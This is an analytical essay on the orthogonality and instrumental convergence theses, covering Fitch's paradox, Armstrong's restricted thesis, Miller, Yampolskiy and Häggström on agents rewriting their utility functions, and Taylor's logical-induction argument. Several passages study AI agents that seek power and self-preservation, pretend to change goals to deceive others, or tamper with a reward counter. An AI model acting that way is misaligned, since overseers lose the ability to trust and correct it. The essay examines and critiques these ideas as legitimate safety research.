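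DL adds that the agent's original utility function "became irrelevant", because intelligence overrides a given goal as it overrides instinct. If this is right, instrumental convergence holds for every intelligent agent, a much stronger claim than Thorstad thinks any of its leading defences establishes. Orthogonality would also be false, because no intelligent agent could keep paperclip-making as its final goal.

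### Fitch's paradox

The logician Frederic Fitch published the paradox in 1963. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), he got the proof from an anonymous referee in 1945, and scholars identified the referee as Alonzo Church in 2005. The proof is a problem for anyone who thinks every truth is knowable, meaning that someone could know it at some time.

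Suppose a bowl holds an even number of grains of sugar, and the sugar dissolves before anyone counts them. Let q be the statement that the number was even, and write Kq for "someone, at some time, knows q". Since q is true and nobody ever knows it, the statement "q ∧ ¬Kq" (q, and nobody ever knows q) is also true. But nobody could know this second statement:

1. Suppose someone knows q ∧ ¬Kq.
2. Anyone who knows that two things are both true knows each of them. So someone knows q, and someone knows ¬Kq.
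3. People can know only what is true. So ¬Kq is true, and nobody ever knows q.
4. This contradicts step 2, so nobody can know q ∧ ¬Kq.

If there is a truth that nobody ever knows, then there is also a truth that nobody could know. Equivalently, if every truth is knowable, then each truth is known by someone at some time, which is absurd.

Church himself doubted the second step. He wrote that a person might believe that two things are both true without believing each of them, since "it is an empirical fact that there are fools". In *Unknowable Truths* (2024), Goodsell, Hawthorne and Yli-Vakkuri agree that this objection is strong, but offer new arguments for unknowable truths that don't need the step.

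Even if such truths exist, they give DL little support. Someone could have counted the grains, so q itself was knowable. Only the combined statement is unknowable, because if anyone learned q, the combined statement would be false. Even an agent that controlled the whole universe could not know it. More computers would not help an agent learn these truths, just as they would not help it prove statements independent of its formal system, so the existence of such truths gives the agent no reason to gather resources.

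Gödel's theorems concern statements in a formal system, such as whether a program stops, rather than goals. Fitch's proof applies to truths of any kind, but it doesn't show that any of the unknowable ones are about what the agent should want. The agent can still correctly conclude that it doesn't know everything, but it could learn that from any event it failed to predict.

### What the agent might not know

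DL's third step is ambiguous. It could mean that the agent doesn't know a fact that matters to its present goal, such as that an asteroid is heading for its paperclip factory. It could also mean that there is a goal the agent should have but doesn't, such as making stamps.

If the step is about facts, it is true, and the agent has a reason to look for threats. A near-identical argument on a European Commission forum, *AGI is impossible to control*, concludes that because unknown threats are possible, the agent needs to find and eliminate them. Kristijonas Cyras replied there that this last step doesn't follow from the others and essentially restates the instrumental convergence thesis.

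The LessWrong commenter Gerardus Mercator argues that a paperclip maker would not put off its goal forever. Suppose its utility is the number of paperclips in existence, added up over all time. If it spends all its effort on preserving itself, it never makes a paperclip and scores 0. If it first makes one paperclip and then preserves itself, it scores p·x on average, where p is its chance of making the paperclip and x is the paperclip's expected life. With p = 0.9 and x = 1,000 years, the score is 900. Making the paperclip may slightly reduce the agent's chance of survival, but the agent values survival only as a means to more paperclips.

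This shows that the goal still matters. It should not reassure anyone in the agent's way, because the better plan still consists almost entirely of self-preservation. Mercator accepts that the agent would probably seek power, perhaps as much as it could get, but not forever.

To reach DL's full conclusion, the third step must be about unknown goals. An agent that maximises expected utility chooses the action a with the highest value of

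EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

An agent that discovers its own ignorance may change its probabilities P, but the discovery doesn't change its utility function U. If U counts only paperclips, a world full of stamps scores 0, even if stamps matter by some other standard.

### Agents that are unsure of their goal

Designers could build an agent that is uncertain about its own final goal. Suppose an agent can either equip itself to make one product and produce ten units, or first gather resources for a general-purpose factory, which can make any product but leaves time for only six units. One agent wants paperclips. Another wants whichever of ten products its designers have in mind, and thinks each is equally likely. The table gives the expected number of units of the right product.

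| Plan | Wants paperclips | Unsure, but will find out in time | Unsure, and will never find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make ten paperclips now | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Build the general factory, then make six units | 6 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Gather resources forever | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent that will find out its goal should gather resources first, much as DL predicts. The agent that wants paperclips should start making them. If the factory could produce 12 units, this agent would build it too, but only to make paperclips. Gathering resources forever is the worst plan for all of these agents, including the one that will never find out its goal, which does better by guessing.

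The agent also has to be quite unsure about its goal. If it thinks there is a 99% chance that its goal is paperclips, making them now is worth 9.9 and building the factory is worth 6. The factory is better only if that chance is below 60%.

DL might reply that the unknown goal could be much more important than paperclips. If a unit of any other product were worth 1,000 times as much, a 1% chance would be enough, because the factory would be worth 6 × (0.99 + 0.01 × 1,000), or about 66. But the figure of 1,000 has to come from the agent's utility function, and a utility function that counts only paperclips doesn't contain one.

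Uncertainty doesn't have to lead to power-seeking either. If asking its designers what they want takes the agent only as long as making one unit, it can then make nine units of the right product, which is better than building the factory. Stuart Russell has proposed building AI systems that are uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to consult people and accept correction.

The theorems on power-seeking by Turner, Tarsney and their colleagues also consider many possible goals, but they do so because we don't know the agent's goal, even though the agent does. DL's argument treats our uncertainty as if it were the agent's own.

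### Goals that will change

DL has replied to several of these objections in the comment threads. One reply is that an intelligent agent should sort things into valuable, not valuable and unknown. For example, a traveller may reasonably carry a mysterious object they find in case it proves useful, and an airline passenger may accept free checked baggage before having a use for it. DL sees no reason why this reasoning should apply only to instrumental goals.

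But the traveller and the passenger already want things that the object or the baggage might help them get. If they didn't, carrying the object would be no better than leaving it. An "unknown" category can affect an agent's choices only if the agent's utility function gives that category some weight, and an agent with such a utility function has been built to be uncertain, like the ones in the table.

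DL also argues that an agent can't be sure its goal will stay the same. In *Terminal goal vs Intelligence*, an agent wants to make cups but knows that on New Year's Eve its goal will change to making paperclips. Its only available action is to start a paperclip factory. DL thinks an intelligent agent would start the factory immediately.

A critic replied in another thread that the agent would have no preference about when to start, since every starting time gives the same number of cups. DL had given three chatbots a version of the scenario in which the factory takes six hours to start producing. Two chose 6 p.m. on New Year's Eve and one chose midnight.

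The answer depends on the agent's goal. One commenter suggests that it has a single unchanging goal, "cups until 2025, thenceforth paperclips". That agent should start the factory in time. An agent that now wants only cups is indifferent, and DL is right that it has no reason to refuse. But if starting the factory early meant making even one fewer cup, this agent would wait.

The critic also imagines a kind person with a 1% chance of someday becoming a violent psychopath. This person would not start noting other people's weaknesses in case they became useful later, and might warn people instead. DL replies that it would be reasonable to try to stop yourself but also to order torture equipment in case you fail. Ordering the equipment is hard to accept as the more intelligent choice, because the person, who is still kind, does not want it to exist.

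Someone who hates chocolate but will love it tomorrow may well buy some today, because they want to enjoy themselves on both days. A paperclip maker that expects to become a stamp maker has no such lasting goal. The critic expects it to make as many paperclips as it can before the change, then perhaps destroy itself to protect the paperclips. So an agent that foresees a change of goal has reason to prevent it, as Omohundro predicted.

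DL also recommends robust decision-making, a method for choosing actions that work well across many possible futures when the probabilities are unknown. The method helps an agent that doesn't know what will happen, but it can't supply a goal, because it already requires a standard for what counts as working well.

### Whether this refutes orthogonality

A commenter on *Orthogonality Thesis burden of proof* accepts that power-seeking is convergent but points out that orthogonality is about which goals an agent can have, not how it will behave. DL answers that any intelligence able to understand its own ignorance can only seek power. To refute orthogonality, DL therefore has to show that no intelligent agent can understand its ignorance and still pursue its original goal.

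An agent could predict how many cups each plan will produce and choose the plan with the most. It could know Fitch's proof and every other theorem in this section, but none of them changes how many cups a plan will produce. DL objects that this agent isn't intelligent, because a smarter one would notice that something might matter more than cups. But that makes the conclusion true by definition. By Bostrom's definition, this agent could have any level of intelligence.

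In *Orthogonality Thesis seems wrong*, DL argues that the orthogonality thesis assumes there are no objective values, which nobody has shown. A commenter replies that the thesis needs no such assumption, because an intelligent agent could ignore objective values even if they exist.

In *Alignment is not intelligent*, DL argues to the language model Claude that an intelligence with no goal would keep its options open in case it acquired one later. Claude first asks why an intelligence without goals would care about its future preferences, but eventually agrees with DL. Claude's first response was better, because if the intelligence cares about satisfying its future preferences, it already has a goal, and if it doesn't, uncertainty about them gives it no reason to prefer one action to another. A commenter also notes that the orthogonality thesis is about which goals an intelligence can have,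 not about intelligences with none.

### Goals that refer to a discoverable property

Inquiry can make some agents converge, because their goals refer to something they have to find out. Suppose doctors in 1800, who believed that bleeding cured patients, built one machine to bleed patients and another to cure them. As the machines learned more medicine, the one built to cure would stop bleeding most patients, while the one built to bleed would only get better at it.

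Two machines built to cure patients might begin with opposite beliefs about bleeding and come to agree by studying the same cases. This is consistent with orthogonality because their final goals never change. Their agreement gives the machine built for bleeding no reason to join them. The agents that converge here have goals that refer to the same property, whereas DL claims that all intelligent agents converge.

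Fitch was interested in a property of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he published the proof to protect a theory of value. Roughly, the theory was that something is valuable to you if knowing some truth would make you want it. This resembles DL's suggestion that the agent might care about something without knowing it.

Fitch restricted this theory to knowable truths because unknowable ones would make everything valuable to everyone. If nobody can know a truth, then "if you knew it, you would want this" has an impossible condition, and on the usual account such a statement is automatically true. An agent designed to pursue value in Fitch's sense would have a reason to investigate, but it could ignore the unknowable truths that DL's argument relies on.

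Whether inquiry leads agents to agree also depends on the property. Suppose two agents both want to collect programs that never stop. Whether a program stops is limit computable, so for each program the agents can eventually settle on the same correct answer. Now suppose they both want programs that stop on every input. That property is not limit computable, so if the agents use different methods of guessing, they could disagree about some programs forever, even though they have the same goal and can run the same tests.

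## Goals that greater intelligence would rule out or change

Some goals are hard for an agent to keep as it becomes more intelligent. Stuart Armstrong defends the orthogonality thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*, but he begins by admitting that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". His first example is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself.

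The difficulty appears in the systems T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each of which adds the soundness schema for the one before. No consistent system can prove its own Gödel statement, but each system here can prove the Gödel statement of the one before. Suppose the agent reasons in T₃ and an upgrade would give it T₄. It therefore wants to prove G₄, the Gödel statement of T₄. It can't do this in T₃, which is weaker than T₄, or in T₄ itself. If it reached T₅, it could prove G₄, but its goal would then be to prove G₆, because the more intelligent being it could become would reason in T₆.

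After an upgrade, the agent can keep the wording of its goal or the statement it is trying to prove, but not both. If it always wanted to prove G₄ specifically, its goal is an ordinary one that more intelligence helps it achieve. If it keeps the wording, each upgrade changes the statement it has to prove, so no upgrade brings it closer to its goal.

This exception is narrow, because the example shows only that one agent can't keep the same target through every upgrade. In a footnote, Armstrong allows that an agent can have a logically impossible goal, such as disproving a basic rule of logic. By the same standard, an agent in T₃ can want to prove G₄, and an agent in T₅ can want to prove G₆.

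### Goals about intelligence, and goals too large to hold

Armstrong sets aside all goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wants to be much less efficient could start at any level of intelligence, but it would not stay there, and it is hard to see how it became intelligent. A goal can also refer to the agent's intelligence indirectly, as when an agent wants to impress people who want it to be less efficient. Even agents with such goals might improve themselves for a while, for example to stop their designers from repairing them later.

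He also excludes goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe or one that takes the agent twenty years to check.

This second exclusion covers nearly all goals in a mathematical sense. Suppose 300 yes-or-no facts describe the world completely, which allows 2^300, or about 10^90, possible worlds. A goal that marks each world as good or bad without any pattern takes one bit per world to store. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so no agent could store such a goal, however intelligent it was. The goals that people worry about, such as making paperclips, have short descriptions, so this exclusion does not cover them.

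A goal that is slow to check is less of a problem than one that takes a long description to specify, because an agent doesn't have to check its goal exactly before every action. It can use a quick estimate, as a company does when it judges a ten-year project by its first-quarter results.

### Goals that no program can check

Suppose an agent wants to write as many different non-halting programs as possible. No program can correctly score every collection the agent might produce, because that would solve the halting problem. But the agent chooses which programs to write, so it can write "ignore the number 00000001 and loop forever" and do the same with every other eight-digit number. This gives 100 million programs, and one short proof shows that none of them halts.

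If each program has 20 characters, the collection of 100 million programs fills 2 billion characters of storage. An agent with a halting oracle could fit more programs in the same storage by finding shorter ones that never halt. But an alphabet of 50 symbols allows only about 319 million texts of up to five characters, so fewer than 400 million programs would fit even if every short text were a program that never halts. The oracle would therefore enlarge the first agent's collection by less than a factor of four. Five times as much storage would help it more, so it has an ordinary reason to acquire resources.

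An agent that acts on probabilities can also include programs whose behaviour it can't prove. It could count Antihydra, an unsolved six-state Turing machine, as nearly a full point.

We could try to make the goal harder by asking for programs that never halt but that the agent's own formal system can't prove never halt. The agent could then write programs that search that system for a contradiction, adding a different number to each to make them distinct. If the system is consistent, all of these programs qualify. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that the system can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so the agent has to rely on its confidence that it is. An agent allowed to act only on what it can prove could never justify writing one of these programs.

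The halting problem matters more when somebody else chooses the programs. Suppose the agent is given a library of programs and has to delete the ones that halt and keep the rest. It can run them all in parallel and delete each one when it halts. It will eventually treat every program correctly, but it may never know that it has finished.

### Armstrong's restricted thesis

Armstrong argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is "of feasible complexity" and does not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence. He considers only high intelligence because it is always possible to make an agent less efficient.

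Armstrong's argument starts with AIXI, the uncomputable ideal agent. We can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal, and AIXI then pursues that goal better than any other agent. Since AIXI cannot exist in our world, Armstrong next imagines an AIXI-like designer that has the goal and must build an AI that could exist here. The designer would use its vast intelligence to build the feasible agent that best achieves the goal, and this would be the highly intelligent agent that the thesis requires. Armstrong argues that if the designer can succeed in the thought experiment, the agent it builds can exist, even though the designer cannot.

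He then lists what anyone who denies the thesis must accept. For some goal G:

- No efficient real-world algorithm can have goal G.
- A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one.
- A highly motivated human society would fail too, even with a million years and huge resources.
- Such a society could not achieve G by its own efforts.
- The same is true of any alien society.
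- No reinforcement learning could produce an efficient agent with goal G.
- No evolutionary pressure could produce one.

Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, especially the one about a society's own efforts, which he thinks contradicts what we know about human nature. The list makes denial look hard to defend, but he acknowledges that the six later claims all follow from the first, so they only illustrate it.

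### Whether an impossible designer can prove anything

The argument that a computable agent exists doesn't need an uncomputable designer, so it holds even if using one seems illegitimate. A particular computer can run fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of up to n bits. If each would achieve the goal to some expected degree, at least one does best. That program exists even if no procedure can find it, just as either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" correctly answers whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, though we don't yet know which.

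The best program might, however, contain facts that nobody could work out. Suppose the designer knows how many programs of up to 100 bits eventually halt when they run without input. This number fits into 101 bits. A program that contains it can run all of those programs side by side until that many have halted, and then correctly report that the rest never will. This would take far too long to be useful, but it shows how an uncomputable designer can give a finite program information that no general method could discover. The argument therefore shows that a program can exist without showing that people could build it.

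It also doesn't show that the best program would be effective. For Yudkowsky's goal of making a cryptographic hash of the universe equal zero, the best feasible agent might do no better than chance. Armstrong also needs the premise that the designer would succeed. Yudkowsky's example of people paid to make paperclips supports this premise for that goal.

A commenter on Armstrong's LessWrong draft of *General purpose intelligence* pointed out that AIXI maximises a reward it receives through its senses, not the number of paperclips in the world. If that reward came from a paperclip counter, AIXI might design a robot that tampers with the counter. Armstrong accepted the correction, and the published version refers to reward signals and measurable goals. The version of the argument with finitely many programs avoids the problem, since we can rank the programs by how many paperclips they produce.

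It also doesn't matter that AIXI can't model a world that contains itself, because the robot it designs is an ordinary program, which AIXI can include in its model of the world.

Armstrong makes the weaker claim that high intelligence puts very little constraint on the final goals of AIs that people could build. One of his constructions joins two parts into a single AI. One part has human-level ability and cares most about its own survival. The other is a simple monitor that measures progress towards a goal G and is set to erase the first part if progress is too slow. The combined AI pursues G because its intelligent part must make progress towards G to survive.

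The draft's design for a superintelligent AI connects a human-level AI with goal G to a machine that accurately answers questions about the world. The AI uses the machine to predict what each possible action would lead to, then chooses the action that best serves G. An opponent of this design would have to explain why accurate predictions could serve some goals and not others.

Another commenter suggested that an agent might need philosophical ability to improve itself beyond some level, and that this ability might lead every agent to the same goal. Armstrong replied that we don't know enough to rule this out, but that calling it likely would take just as much knowledge. A third commenter asked why philosophical ability should have this effect if mathematical ability doesn't, and the suggestion is unconvincing without an answer to that question.

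### The objection from self-reference

The LessWrong post *Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis* argues that Armstrong's exception for goals about intelligence is much broader than it looks. An AI that plays chess can ignore itself, but an AI that tries to improve the physical world is part of that world, so its picture of the world must include itself and its goal must refer to its own machinery.

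The post divides such an AI into a world model meant to predict accurately, a value function that ranks possible worlds, and a search function that chooses actions to bring about a highly ranked world. If the search function is much more capable than the model, it may corrupt the model so that everything appears to be going well. If the model is much more capable, it may give the search function false predictions so that its actions make the world easier to predict. The post concludes that a powerful AI must value keeping its world model intact, so it can't have just any values.

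The most direct reply, from the comments, is that an accurate model is an instrumental subgoal. An agent that aims to make paperclips needs to know where the wire is, so it already has a reason to protect its model.

The danger of corruption depends on how the agent scores its plans. Suppose one plan makes 100 paperclips, and another makes none but rewires a counter to show a million. An agent that scores plans by the counter chooses the second. An agent that uses its present model to predict the number of real paperclips scores the plans at 100 and 0, so it chooses the first. As one commenter points out, the agent that uses the counter never had the goal of making real paperclips, and is doing what its value function specifies.

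Other commenters object to treating the parts of one agent as rivals. To mislead the search function on purpose, the world model would need an accurate picture of the world, a goal of its own and a way to choose which false predictions to make, which would already make it a complete agent. A designer could build such a world model, but a world model doesn't have to be an agent.

The post is right that an agent can't always predict its own choices, as an argument like Turing's shows. But an agent can compare the likely results of its options without first predicting which one it will choose, whether its goal is paperclips or stamps.

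### What an agent might discover about its goal

In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2018) examined four difficulties: self-referential contradictions, a challenge from physics, moral realism and the messiness of human motivation. He judged the criticisms "far from conclusive", but strong enough to justify caution about predictions based on the two theses.

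In Max Tegmark's challenge from physics, an agent learns that its goal doesn't correspond to anything real. Suppose an agent wants as many souls as possible to go to heaven and then concludes that there is no heaven. We can't infer from the two theses what it will do next. If its utility function now scores every outcome as 0, it has no reason to choose one action over another. If its designers gave it a rule for replacing concepts that fail, its behaviour depends on that rule. Greater knowledge undermines the goal in this case, but it doesn't lead all agents towards the same new one.

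Moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, would be a more general threat. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a superintelligence able to reason about ethics would reconsider a goal like making paperclips. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the superintelligence would have to judge any new goal by some standard, and that its present standard is the number of paperclips. If it switched to a worthier goal, its goal had never been simply to make paperclips.

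Häggström admits that this reply is partly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable goal of that kind. The assumption would fail if three disputed claims were all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any agent that knows them will act on them. He doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out. He also describes a middle possibility, suggested by Armstrong, in which reflection leads agents to one of several stable goals. Designers would then have some choice of goal, but less than orthogonality implies.

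### Changing goals to be trusted

An agent might also rewrite its goal because the change serves that goal. Armstrong's designer would choose whichever program best brought about G, and that program might not have G as its own final goal. For example, other agents that could inspect the program might help it more if it had a different goal.

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) expect an agent to change its utility function if the change would better serve its original one. This will usually happen only if the agent cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe its utility function.

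One of their examples is a promise to Alice. Suppose her help is worth 100 paperclips to an agent, and she will help only if she expects a reward that costs the agent 10. Once she has helped, an agent that wants only paperclips has no reason to pay, so Alice foresees this and refuses. Now suppose the agent first gives itself a penalty of 20 paperclips for breaking a promise, and Alice can see the change. She helps, the agent pays her, and it ends up 90 paperclips better off.

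An agent that couldn't predict Alice's reasoning would not make this change. Two agents that start with the same goal in the same environment could therefore end up with different goals because one is more intelligent. Miller and colleagues count this as a violation of strong orthogonality, but they use the term differently from Yudkowsky.

| | Weak orthogonality | Strong orthogonality |
|---|---|---|
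| Yudkowsky | Some possible agent pursues the goal | Pursuing the goal adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself |
| Miller and colleagues | Almost any goal and level of intelligence can go together in some environment | They can go together in any environment |

The Alice example is evidence against only the claim in the lower right of the table. For the same reason, she would distrust an agent that wanted human happiness if breaking its promise would produce more happiness. The extra difficulty comes from the agent's situation, not from building an agent with a particular goal.

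In the published reviews of *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, a referee asked why the agent couldn't keep its old utility function and behave as the new one would require. Miller and colleagues answer with an example in which a villain has a gun and a scanner that reads utility functions. The villain threatens to shoot the agent and destroy everything it values unless it changes its utility function. Making the change is then the agent's best action, because the scanner would show if it had changed only its behaviour.

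Another referee pointed out that an agent using updateless decision theory could often get the same benefits without changing its goal. Such an agent would pay Alice because paying is part of the policy it would have chosen beforehand. If Alice can verify this, the agent can keep paperclips as its only goal. FairBot, which cooperates when it can prove that its opponent will, also earns trust through its decision rule, not a new goal. Miller and colleagues chose not to discuss updateless decision theory in the paper.

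This answer works when other agents care about behaviour, but the villain cares about the goal itself. The theorems by Demski and colleagues on self-modification exclude such cases by assuming that expected utility depends only on what an agent does. The right response to the villain is disputed. In Häggström's version, a more powerful AI orders a paperclip maker to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maker refuses, the more powerful AI will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it obeys, it gets 10^17 paperclips. Häggström thinks the paperclip maker should obey under both classical decision theories. He adds that it would apparently refuse under functional decision theory, a newer approach meant partly to protect agents from blackmail.

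### Honesty, pretence and competition

An agent can leave itself worse off by making itself honest. Miller and colleagues describe an agent that defends a castle, which is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves the castle alone if it is known to be strong, destroys it if it is known to be weak, and otherwise raids the fields around it. If the agent can lie, the attacker can't trust its statements and always raids. If it can't lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak. Suppose the agent loses 10 in a raid and 100 if the castle is destroyed. The agent that can lie always loses 10, while the honest agent loses either 0 or 100, which averages 50.

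A reader's comment on Häggström's (2020) blog post *New AI paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy* suggests that the honest agent could use a public random-number generator to decide when to stay silent about a strong castle. Suppose the attacker destroys the castle only if the chance that it is weak is above 60%. The agent can commit to staying silent two-thirds of the time when the castle is strong, and always when it is weak. When the agent is silent, the chance that the castle is weak is then exactly 60%, so the attacker only raids it. The attacker leaves the castle alone one time in six, and the average loss falls to 8.3. Committing to this policy lets the honest agent do better than the liar without needing to change its goal again.

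An agent would usually prefer to pretend that it has changed its goal rather than actually change it. Suppose a real change is worth 60 paperclips, a successful pretence 100 and a failed one nothing. Pretending is better if its chance of success is above 60%. As an agent becomes more intelligent, it may first realize that changing its goal would be beneficial, and later become good enough at deception not to need the change. An agent powerful enough to ignore everyone else would also have no reason to change its goal. So the effect of intelligence on goals depends on how capable the other agents are.

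Rice's theorem gives an agent that wants to be trusted a reason to make its code easy to check. Miller and colleagues predict that many agents will converge on utility functions that others can verify easily. If they are right, a limit on computation would favour some goals over others, though only among agents that need one another's trust.

Repeated changes can also defeat the original goal. In another of the paper's examples, a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance, and both adopt a goal that weights the two products equally. They then meet a powerful AI that wants more thumbtacks and no paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because, under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The paperclip maker ends up wanting to get rid of paperclips. It could have protected itself by making the first change on the condition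 that it would never accept a later one that was worse by its original goal, but its allies might then have trusted it less.

The paper's most extreme prediction is that agents might converge on nearly the same utility function, whatever they started with. The prediction applies to an environment where many agents with the same technology compete for scarce resources, cannot coordinate, and die if they fall slightly behind. An agent that gives more weight to being a good ally gains resources, so competition pushes this weight towards 100%.

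The referee who raised updateless decision theory doubted that the paper gave enough reason to expect convergence. Agents might instead become more varied, or keep changing forever. And if they did come to share a goal, they might be able to coordinate, which would end the competition that had made their goals converge. In reply, Miller and colleagues stressed that convergence is only a possibility. They also added a section on alliances, in which one agent may lose interest in paperclips as another gains it, so that the total concern for paperclips changes less than any single agent's goal.

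The same referee worried that readers would use the paper to dismiss the risks of AI. The published version added the word "strong" to the title of the 2020 preprint, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, and added a statement that nothing in the analysis weakens the arguments about risk. An AI that still gave even a small weight to paperclips could use up resources that would have supported trillions of people. And if people build an AI that doesn't share their values, the referee noted, they lose their part in the negotiations that follow.

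## Whether beliefs and goals separate in a bounded agent

The scanner in Miller and colleagues' example can read an agent's utility function because the agent stores it separately from its beliefs. Most arguments about orthogonality assume a similar separation. In 2024 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor argued that real agents, which have limited time and memory, don't separate beliefs and goals so neatly, and that some of what they want changes as they think more.

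Taylor uses geometric terms to describe how goals relate to intelligence. If goals are orthogonal to intelligence, an agent can become more intelligent without its goals changing. If they are diagonal, all agents converge on the same final goals as they become more intelligent. Taylor rejects both the diagonal view and Yudkowsky's strong form of orthogonality. Her "obliqueness thesis" is that agents have parts that change with reflection but don't converge. She guesses that the true angle is about 3 degrees from diagonal, though she admits it is unclear what question this answers.

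### A market in mathematical statements

Taylor's main model of a bounded reasoner is logical induction, which she helped to develop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts from a gap in ordinary probability theory, which requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so an ideal reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if nobody has calculated it.

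Their alternative is a market in "mathematical truth futures", as Aaronson calls them in *Stuff That's Happened*. Every mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The price of the share on day n is the reasoner's probability for the statement on that day. A theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved statements. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The traders are programs that read the prices and place orders, and the proofs settle their bets.

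A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it, where "efficient" means that the trader's computing time on day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can run such a market. Their algorithm considers more traders each day and searches for prices at which the traders together can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because a trader's orders must not jump when prices change only slightly.

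One consequence of this condition is that every price eventually settles down. Suppose the price of some statement kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever. A trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at each high, gaining at least 20 cents each time. It would never hold more than one share, so it would never risk more than 40 cents. A logical inductor allows no such trader. Similar arguments show that the final prices behave like ordinary probabilities, with provable statements at $1 and refutable ones at $0.

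The market's prices also come to reflect patterns long before the theorem prover can check the individual cases. If there is no quick way to predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, give a similar result for the halting problem. It covers any list of programs that never stop, provided an efficient procedure can write out the list, with a computable time limit for each program. The price of "this program stops within its limit" approaches zero further down the list, even if no proof shows that the program runs forever.

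All of this holds only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "ultimately impractical".

### Statements that no proof will settle

The theorem prover never settles a bet on an independent statement, but the price of that bet can't fall to zero. If it did, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 in total, yet would own more and more shares that might each be worth $1. For a similar reason, the price can't rise to $1.

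The price can vary between these limits. Suppose the theorem prover uses Peano arithmetic, and consider the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent. One market might settle at 95 cents and another at 60, and the theorem prover would never show either to be wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price must stay a minimum distance from zero and from $1, and that this distance is larger for simpler statements, but this doesn't determine a single price.

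Taylor takes this as evidence against convergence, because two agents can reason well forever and still disagree. The disagreement can also affect what they do. Suppose both agents sort a library of programs and keep only those they are at least 90% sure will never stop. The agent that is 95% sure keeps a program that searches Peano arithmetic for a contradiction, and the agent that is 60% sure deletes it.

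Taylor also uses the open prices as evidence against strong orthogonality, because they change as the market reflects. If set theory is consistent, then so is Peano arithmetic, and Peano arithmetic can prove this implication. Suppose that before the theorem prover finds the proof, a share in the consistency of set theory trades at 90 cents and a share in the consistency of Peano arithmetic at 70. Once the proof is found, a trader can sell the first share, buy the second and keep the 20 cents. If set theory is consistent, the trader owes $1 on the first share and receives $1 from the second. If it isn't, the trader owes nothing. The prices therefore have to change, even though the theorem prover will never settle either statement.

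So the probabilities the market assigns to independent statements change over time and don't converge with those of other markets. We also can't isolate these probabilities in a separate part of the agent, because no program can identify all the independent statements in advance. Taylor adds that researchers have tried and failed to reinterpret logical induction as ordinary Bayesian updating. Success would have made it more plausible that designers could specify a fixed set of starting probabilities.

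These are all beliefs. To include goals, Taylor imagines adding a symbol for utility to the market's language. The market would revise its beliefs about which outcomes have high utility, just as it revises its other beliefs, and this would change what the agent pursued.

The best reply is that an agent's goal can stay fixed while the agent learns more about what the goal requires. Suppose an agent wants to give as many correct answers as possible to questions about whether programs stop. It will change many of its answers as it learns, but it wants the same thing throughout. Each question has a right answer, even when the agent's axioms don't settle it.

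This reply doesn't work for a utility symbol that the designers have only partly defined. If they specify that happiness is good and pain is bad but not how to weigh one against the other, there may be no right answer about how good a painful triumph is. The agent's eventual opinion depends on its starting prices, and Taylor is right that the agent is not simply discovering a fact. But the drift comes from the incomplete goal, and specifying the goal completely would avoid it. Logical induction also doesn't require designers to put utility on the market. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, it is not a decision-making algorithm, and it has no goals of its own.

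### The same choices from different beliefs

Taylor also has a more direct argument that goals can't be independent of intelligence if beliefs aren't. An agent's choices don't reveal where its beliefs end and its values begin. Suppose an agent thinks worlds A and B are equally likely, and its choice has no effect on which one it is in. Now double the weight on A, which makes the probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and halve the utility of everything that happens in A. For any action,

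2/3 · (U_A / 2) + 1/3 · U_B = 2/3 · (1/2 · U_A + 1/2 · U_B),

where U_A and U_B are the original utilities of the action's outcomes in the two worlds. The change multiplies every expected utility by 2/3, so the agent's choices stay the same. The table shows this for two actions.

| Description of the agent | Action | Utility in A | Utility in B | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities 1/2 and 1/2 | Build | 10 | 0 | 5 |
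| Probabilities 1/2 and 1/2 | Wait | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 | Build | 5 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 | Wait | 2 | 5 | 3 |

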